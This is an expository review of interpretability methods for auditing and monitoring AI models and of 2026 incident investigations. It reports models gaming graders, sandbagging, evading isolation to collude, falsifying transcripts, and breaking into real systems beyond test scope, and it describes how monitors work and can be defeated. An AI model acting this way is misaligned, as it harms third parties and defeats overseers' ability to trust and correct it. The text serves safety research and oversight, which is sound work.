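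Even a readable description can be false. Suppose an activation mainly represents that a passage is about the official history of a Korean dynasty. A description that names a king who isn't in the passage will still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. Because the reconstruction error is small, training does little to remove the invented king. In one such case, the passage was about Korean historical records, but the NLA named a source that did not appear in it, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

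Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a "substantial rate". This rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

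These checks are possible because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text, but there is no similar reference for checking a claim about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could recognise a topic from the activation and add thoughts plausible in that context. The heuristics about themes and repetition may also help with claims about reasoning, but the researchers have tested them only on claims about the text.

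### Two findings from the Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

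Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language long before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong confirmation because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate. A behavioural test would have revealed the switching, but it would not have shown as easily where to look for the cause.

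In the second case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had secretly rigged. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might lead an auditor to suspect deception. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to mislead anyone.

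They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's result did. The graph confirms that the model had calculated the answer in advance. It is weaker evidence about intent, because a model could rely on its own calculation and still choose to conceal the disagreement.

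The team also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related details, such as changing carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. Steering could make the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but it worked only about half the time. This shows that the descriptions can capture something the model uses, but not that any particular sentence in them is true.

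### Measuring awareness that the model does not mention

To measure unspoken evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of the model's answers and produced a description for each token. A second model, used for grading, counted an answer as "aware" if at least one description referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97 per cent of the time.

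Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai. False mentions of an evaluation must be much rarer than one in a hundred descriptions in ordinary use, because that error rate would cause about 40 per cent of conversations to be wrongly counted as aware.

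However, they may be more common on benchmarks. SWE-bench problems have a recognisable format, and the NLA sometimes mentioned the benchmark by name. The target may have recognised the benchmark, or the verbaliser may have inferred it from an activation that represented only the format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbaliser has less material for such inferences than a model answering a follow-up question, because it sees one activation instead of the whole text.

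They also tried to change the model's awareness and checked whether the measure followed. Adding a steering vector for testing raised the measured awareness, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged. These results would be expected if the NLA detects the model's belief, but they are also compatible with a weaker interpretation. A competent verbaliser should write about testing when a direction for testing is added to an activation, whether or not the model uses that direction as a belief about its situation.

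The measure can also be too low. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the model mentioned suspecting a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, mainly because the 50 random tokens usually missed the relevant passage. The team therefore recommends using the measure only for comparisons. A score of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time.

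### NLAs in an auditing game

The researchers wanted a test with a known answer, so they reused the model that Sam Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the mistakes of reward models. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover this motive. In earlier rounds of this auditing game, success had depended on access to the training data, either directly or through an SAE trained on it. This time the team trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text.

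Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without one found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found an NLA description of this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA mainly helped agents find what the model's odd behaviours had in common, and did not significantly increase the number they discovered.

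This is an advantage, since a company may have no faulty documents to search for, but several details favoured the NLA. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found the relevant feature, and an NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive. They also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it. That change is reasonable, but it helps reports based on NLAs more than others. Even with these advantages, the agents failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

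Agents that could search only the original training text, which contained the incriminating documents, did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. The results therefore support using NLAs when there is no incriminating text to find, and simpler searches otherwise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree with the objections to NLAs in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*. They call the verbaliser a black box and recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses that other methods can check. The experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which NLA text hardly ever connected a behaviour with its cause, support this recommendation. People investigating the Russian answers got a clue from the descriptions, then worked out the cause and found the evidence themselves.

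The team adds that an NLA might miss information in an activation that the model may be unable to put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor. It also notes that NLAs take a lot of compute, since each activation requires several hundred tokens of text. Reading every token is therefore impractical in conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens, and real audits often exceed that length.

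### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Later audits used both methods. In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card's findings, white-box analysis suggested that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of conversations from the main set of behavioural tests. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the audit also included alignment tests with steering.

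One task in the same model's training prohibited macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. NLA descriptions suggested that it was thinking about a grader and meant the variable to mislead that grader, though it wrote none of these thoughts down. Anyone who read the script could see the misleading variable, but the NLA added evidence about why it was there.

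In July, Anthropic's researchers introduced another way to read activations, the Jacobian lens. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output that people can partly interpret, usually a list of likely words. The logit lens, one of the tools in AuditBench, shows only likely next words, but a concept can matter to a model's reasoning long before it becomes the next word, or without ever appearing in the output. The Jacobian lens is designed to find concepts that the model is poised to put into words. It is named after the Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change that describes how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computations.

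Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to argue that models have a global workspace of reportable thoughts, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. By observing and changing the representations in this workspace, they found reasoning and reactions that did not appear in the model's output. A list of words leaves less room for invention than a paragraph from an NLA, but it leaves more for the reader to interpret. A lens designed to find reportable concepts could also miss a hidden aim that works through automatic processing outside the workspace.

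Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation from the automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of conversations reached this level, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

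cheema's objection is that the system card does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. It is not safe to assume that awareness always improves behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research by Google DeepMind in which Gemini models behaved worse when they interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a game. One model wrote that the "solution" was blackmail. A score of 43 per cent could include both kinds of case. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had at least tried to measure the effect, despite their uncertain interpretation.

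An outside experiment obtained such a measurement for Fable 5.2 without using its internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task they could cheat on, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from one task and a few days' work. An explicit announcement may also affect a model differently from its own suspicion. But the experiment measures the effect's direction and size, and other researchers can repeat it.

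More realistic tests would reduce the need to suppress models' awareness of being tested. In one study, Anthropic gave an AI auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build its scenarios from. A judge then compared each resulting conversation with a real programming session and chose the more realistic of the two. It chose the audit 32.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.6 per cent without these resources. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about 50 per cent of the time, so tests are still often recognisable, at least to a model looking for differences.

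### Effects on release decisions

No interpretability result is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the release of a Claude model. For Sonnet 4.5, the steering experiments supported the decision to release. Anthropic judged the model very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, partly because it did no worse than older models even when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. Because this compares the model with those already in use, the bar for release could drop over time if one of them turned out to be worse than people thought. Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release.

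The NLA descriptions of Russian answers had the clearest practical effect, leading researchers to faulty training data. This finding helped Anthropic understand a defect in an early version of Opus 4.6, but it did not establish whether the finished model was safe.

Anthropic's overall assessment later changed for other reasons. In June 2026 the Mythos 5 system card described the risk from misalignment as "very low". For Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised it to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2, although the white-box measure of awareness had risen from 35 to 43 per cent since Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees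 with the rating but complains that such assessments are ultimately a matter of "vibes", because nobody knows what result would have changed them.

Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, including the ability to steer them during tests, because a deceptive model could recognise an evaluation and behave harmlessly. Without that access, governments and independent testers may soon be unable to verify a developer's claims about loss of control.

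## Monitoring and incident investigations in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. As well as audits, developers therefore need monitors that catch misbehaviour as it happens and investigations that explain it afterwards. Interpretability is now used regularly in monitoring but has so far contributed little to investigations.

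### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes how the company monitors the agents it uses internally. The system has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, and layer 0 consists of activation probes. The main advantage of probes is that they add almost nothing to the cost of running an agent, because they only combine activations that the model has already computed. Having a second language model of similar ability read everything the agent does could double that cost.

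Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer. Unlike a probe, which scores one property, a language model can also consider what the agent's instructions allowed. Layers 2 and 3 are an investigative agent and an automated investigation, which can gather evidence beyond what they receive. People then decide how to respond, ideally before the incident gets worse.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has red teams look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents are realistic, but there are few of them. OpenAI can simulate as many attacks as it likes, but these, like planted flaws, may not resemble real misbehaviour. Audits of current traffic can measure false alarms, and can also find missed misbehaviour if they include activity that no monitor flagged. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports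 several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as of July, confirming that monitors can be defeated.

### A filter for rare events

When serious misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. If 100 transcripts in a million show such misbehaviour, a probe that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its flags are far too unreliable to establish on their own that an agent has misbehaved.

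The same probe is useful as a first filter, because it leaves about 10,000 transcripts for closer reading instead of a million. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives plausible error rates for the next stage. In that study, language models reviewed transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. The table applies the sandbagging figures to the transcripts the probe flagged, and then again to those still flagged after that review.

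| Stage | Transcripts read | Bad ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| First review | 10,089 | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Second review | 572 | 58 | 25 | 70% |

Without the probe, a reviewer with these error rates would have to read all one million transcripts, and would catch 80 bad ones while raising about 50,000 false alarms.

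The table is optimistic because it assumes the stages make mistakes independently. An agent testing a security flaw with permission might set off the probe and also confuse the reviewer. Each stage also misses some bad transcripts, and the later stages cannot recover the ten the probe missed unless they also sample unflagged transcripts. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors do not yet seem suitable where catching nearly every case is essential, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

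Anthropic filtered transcripts in a similar way when it looked for further incidents, but without interpretability. It first searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9 per cent) to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A text search was enough for the first stage because internet access leaves obvious traces in a transcript, but a probe is more useful for properties that leave no obvious traces.

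A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out transcripts, even if the monitor makes no errors on those it reads. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered that set only while collecting material for outside investigators.

### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, a much more common kind of misbehaviour. The researchers ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures reflect a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution, which is clearly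 cheating when the instructions forbid it, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which an honest model might do too.

The researchers computed a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To learn what it represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into maps and back, which cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible signal. Neither text involves a coding task, so the direction probably doesn't just reflect quirks of the code examples.

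But these texts only describe cheating, so a monitor based on this direction might flag an agent that is repairing a faulty grader or writing about Goodhart's law. The most informative test would be on honest runs in which the model has good reason to think about cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought miss. The second result would justify using the probes, since a probe that found only what a text monitor already finds would save money but add no information. The comparison is convincing only if both monitors raise about the same number of false alarms, because any detector can catch more by flagging more. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but outsiders can repeat the experiments because all three models are open.

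A probe's flags are more often correct when reward hacking is common. If half of 1,000 runs involve cheating, the probe from the earlier example makes 450 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its flags are correct, compared with 0.9 per cent when only one transcript in 10,000 is bad. Success at detecting reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a probe could serve as an alarm for rare sabotage. It is better evidence for the uses Goodfire proposes, such as pausing runs in which a model is cheating and finding training tasks that are impossible or easy to cheat on, which a developer can correct without being certain about any single run.

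Lindsey, at Anthropic, thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can produce false descriptions, and a monitor based on them would have the same flaw.

The cybersecurity incidents show why monitors that read activations could still be worth having. When Anthropic ran its current monitors on records of the incidents, the new ones that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. New monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations could avoid this mistake only if the activations reveal something that the text does not.

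### What Claude believed

In all four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the task was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model mostly described its actions as part of a simulation.

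In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude seemed to have believed that its targets were simulated. Its researchers then read the reasoning more closely, interrupted the transcripts with questions, reran the model on edited transcripts and examined its activations. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its July explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

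Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model followed only 1 per cent of its actions with a clear statement that the evidence was real. So it could recognise the signs, but interpreted them differently during the task.

The researchers then tested whether the model's view of the environment affected its actions. They went back to the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of them. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent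 of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. These reruns are good evidence that the model's stated doubts had little influence on its actions, but they cannot establish whether it believed the environment was a simulation when it said so.

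To find out, the researchers applied an NLA to 234 actions for which the model had explicitly referred to a simulation. In 44 of them (19 per cent), the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The researchers also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control sentences.

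Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. They may be even weaker evidence than that. The NLA's verbaliser, which started as a copy of the model, receives each activation without the rest of the transcript. The separate copies that were shown the evidence out of context usually called it real, so the NLA might do the same even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed the environment was simulated. A useful control would be to run the NLA on a task where the environment really is simulated and count how often the NLA describes that environment as real.

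The NLA's output also suggested that the model was sometimes rationalising. When asked about its situation, Mythos 5 often answered that its actions were harmless because nothing was real. In 103 of 2,430 such answers (4 per cent), the NLA's output repeatedly described the model as doing something like "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text accurately, since the model was writing an argument that would let it continue.

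The investigation of an internal research model that had broken into other companies' systems used a comparison group. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not attack real targets but then continued with its task, and the NLA showed consistent signs of rationalisation in ten of them. It showed none in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is the right kind of comparison, but a signal that appears in fewer than 5 per cent of answers could easily be absent from a small group by chance. The comparison group would need about 60 answers to make that unlikely.

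In the original transcript, this model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when they gave it permission to abandon a broken task, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that giving such permission could be a practical remedy, and the researchers did not need access to the model's activations to find it.

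Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It was also investigating its own models, and has since given METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report on the same events. In that incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A configuration error therefore cannot fully explain this kind of behaviour.

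### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI led by three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

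About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. Many had cybersecurity tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to fool the program that scored them. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal answers. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and of 30 agents the team picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent.

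This is strong evidence about who did what, because the agents acted on each other's messages, but weaker evidence about what they were thinking, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the team checked contained falsified passages. These were all small, but the team might have missed better falsifications.

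The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents do much of the analysis. They describe these agents as often unreliable. Hall and Thompson quote their warning that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake when they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its environment was simulated.

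OpenAI limited the investigation to particular dates, excluded earlier incidents during training, and had the right to remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that they disclose any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

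A more serious limitation was that the investigators could not run the main model involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes their statement that they could not query it and that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could not either. They therefore could not edit a transcript and see whether this model would still join the attack, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos 5. Henry also searched METR's and OpenAI's reports and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either.

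Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had tried to read it. That description is fair, but stopping the attack may not have required reading the model's activations. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because the agents openly discussed cheating on a message board, which is not hard to detect with a monitor that reads text.

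Access to activations might have helped more with questions about motive, such as whether agents that called the attack out of scope had reservations they did not write down. Anthropic had this access for Mythos 5 but found only weak evidence about what the model believed. The company learned more by changing the transcript and running the model again. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations.

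## Proposals to make interpretability part of a safety standard

Developers now use interpretability in audits and monitors voluntarily, and they decide what the results mean. Since 2023 researchers have proposed stricter requirements, none of which has become a standard. Some proposals would require a company to show that it understands a model before releasing it, while others would require an interpretability claim to pass specified tests before anyone relied on it.

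### Evaluating the developer's understanding

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, companies and governments began to develop evaluations for advanced AI, and Evan Hubinger worried that they would settle on the wrong kind. His post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* accepts behavioural tests as a way to measure what a model can do. A model that hides an ability will have trouble continuing to hide it once testers train it directly on the task. The sandbagging game later gave this some support, when training on one worked example brought back a model's hidden ability. Pretending to be aligned is much easier, because the model only has to behave well whenever someone might be testing it. Hubinger developed this distinction in a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*

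He also feared that a weak standard would be hard to replace. If passing an outsider's behavioural tests came to mean that a model was safe, companies would have little reason to do the harder work of checking for deception.

Hubinger therefore proposed evaluating the developer as well as the model. A company would have to show that it understood what kind of model its training had produced and why, and the requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. He expected the public to find this reasonable, since few other industries sell powerful products that their makers do not understand.

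Hubinger acknowledged that the proposal lacked a way to measure understanding. One candidate was causal scrubbing, in which a researcher states which inputs a component should treat as equivalent, swaps the component's activations between those inputs, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. But a developer could pass without showing any understanding by claiming that every component matters for every behaviour, because that claim permits no swaps and the behaviour therefore never changes. The test also averages over a chosen set of inputs, so it can miss rare failures, as behavioural tests can.

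The compact proofs for group networks closed the first loophole a year later, because an explanation that includes the whole network saves no computation. But nobody can produce a useful proof of this kind for a large language model.

Hubinger went on to work at Anthropic on model organisms and on stress-testing the company's alignment methods. He discusses this work in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Auditing games, which rely on model organisms, are now the closest thing to the test he wanted, but no rule makes a release depend on the result.

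### From an interpretability case to risk reports

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. The company had not yet written the rules for level 4, but it suggested they might require developers to use interpretability to show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways. It described this as an unsolved research problem.

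In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, sketched three possible safety cases for ASL-4, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, one sketch relied on interpretability and another on AI control, which means restrictions and monitoring that should work even if the model is misaligned. The third analysed whether training had given the model any incentive to commit sabotage. Grosse wrote that the sketches were not an official plan and that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

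Anthropic later wrote a real safety case for Claude Opus 4 as a pilot. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report on nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. Developers usually argue that a model is unable to cause great harm, has no inclination to, or could not get away with it. Bowman found this approach inadequate for today's models. An interpretability case would mainly support the claim about inclination, so even a good one would have solved only part of the problem.

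In February 2026 Anthropic stopped organising its plans for future models around safety levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold, and commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The first policy had raised the possibility of requiring an interpretability result, but the new one does not specify what kind of evidence the argument should use.

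### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Hubinger and Grosse started with the decision to release a model and looked for evidence that could support it, whereas Lee and colleagues start with the evidence and link each of their three criteria to a use. Engineers need falsifiable claims to repair faults, because they have to know what would count as a failed repair. Evaluators need reproducible claims to detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and developers need predictive claims to anticipate failures that nobody has seen.

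| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to reach its answer through concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. A doctor can correct one of these concepts and see whether the diagnosis improves, which makes the explanation falsifiable. But the concepts seldom carry over to another task. Attention maps show which words a model drew information from, but they often give a description that no experiment could contradict. SAEs fail on reproducibility because their latents depend on the SAE's training data. In one case, a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text did not work on ordinary web text.

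Lee and colleagues give a good example of a question that researchers could not answer from scores. Some datasets for testing whether one sentence implies another had a flaw that allowed a model to guess the answer from only one of the sentences. Many researchers tried to stop models from taking this shortcut, but later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use it. A flaw in a test therefore does not show that a model exploits it, and an explanation of the model's reasoning could in principle have resolved the question sooner.

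The grades are of limited use for a standard. Lee and colleagues set no threshold for a pass, and the grade "maybe" is very vague. The table also omits circuits, steering vectors and NLAs, which developers now use on frontier models. The criteria are more useful. Lee and colleagues argue that a falsifiable and reproducible claim is not enough to act on, because two interpretations can meet both conditions and still disagree about new situations. By this reasoning, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the right kind of test when they asked whether white-box tools helped an agent predict the effects of editing a prompt, and they found that the tools did not help.

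### Five dimensions for scoring an explanation

Barez and colleagues turned similar concerns into formulas in November 2026. Their framework scores an explanation on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of changing the components? | Correlation between the two across prompts |
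| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance without them, and with them alone |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

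An evaluator specifies the model, layers and behaviour in advance and reports on all five dimensions, so a developer could not publish only the most favourable number.

Causal validity matters most for a claim that a developer has found the mechanism behind a behaviour. Two of its scores are

*necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / (normal performance)*

*sufficiency = (performance with only the circuit active) / (normal performance)*.

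Suppose a model answers a certain type of question with an accuracy of 0.90. When researchers ablate a proposed circuit, accuracy falls to 0.27. When they keep the circuit and replace everything else with reference activations, accuracy is 0.72. The scores are then

*necessity = 1 − 0.27/0.90 = 0.70*

*sufficiency = 0.72/0.90 = 0.80*.

The model therefore keeps 30 per cent of its performance without the circuit, and the circuit alone achieves 80 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, which suggests that the circuit and the rest of the network can do some of the same work.

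For a multiple-choice test, the remaining 30 per cent may mean very little. With four options, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so 0.27 is barely better than chance. The ablation removed 0.63 of the model's 0.65 advantage over guessing, or 97 per cent, while the circuit alone provides 0.47, or 72 per cent. Measured this way, the circuit looks almost entirely necessary but less sufficient than before. The formulas do not subtract chance performance, so two evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how good the explanation is.

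### What the remaining 30 per cent means for safety

A harmful action usually has no such level of chance performance. Suppose a model organism inserts a security hole at a rate of 0.90 when it sees its trigger, and ablating the circuit reduces the rate to 0.27. The remaining 30 per cent of the original rate is real sabotage. If the model has ten independent opportunities, the chance of at least one hole is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96 per cent. A developer who disabled this circuit and declared the model safe would be badly wrong, even though a necessity of 0.70 would be a respectable scientific result.

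The average also does not show how the remaining sabotage is spread over prompts. Ablation might reduce the rate from 0.90 to 0.27 on every prompt, or it might reduce the rate to zero on 70 per cent of prompts and have no effect on the other 30 per cent, which gives the same average. In the second case the model probably has another route to the same action, and it will be as dangerous as before whenever a prompt activates that route. The measure of completeness in the table would be 100 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, and the developer could then study what the unaffected prompts have in common.

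A circuit can also be necessary because the model needs it for almost everything. Specificity measures this by dividing the effect of ablation on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control tasks. In this example the effect on the target is 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63. If ablation also lowers performance on two control tasks by 0.07 and 0.20, specificity is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70. Without the second control task it would be 0.63/0.70, or 0.90. A standard would have to specify the control tasks, or developers could improve their scores by leaving some out.

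The framework guards against the trick that defeated causal scrubbing, which is to name the whole network as the circuit. That circuit would score perfectly on sufficiency and high on necessity, but Barez and colleagues also compare each circuit with random sets of components of the same size. The only set as large as the whole network is the network itself, so the claimed circuit would do no better than the random sets.

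Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point. They accept that other formulas might be better, that nobody has a principled basis for the thresholds, and that a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies. A more basic difficulty for release decisions is that the evaluator has to name a behaviour and collect prompts that produce it, which nobody can do for a hidden aim that has not yet appeared in the model's behaviour.

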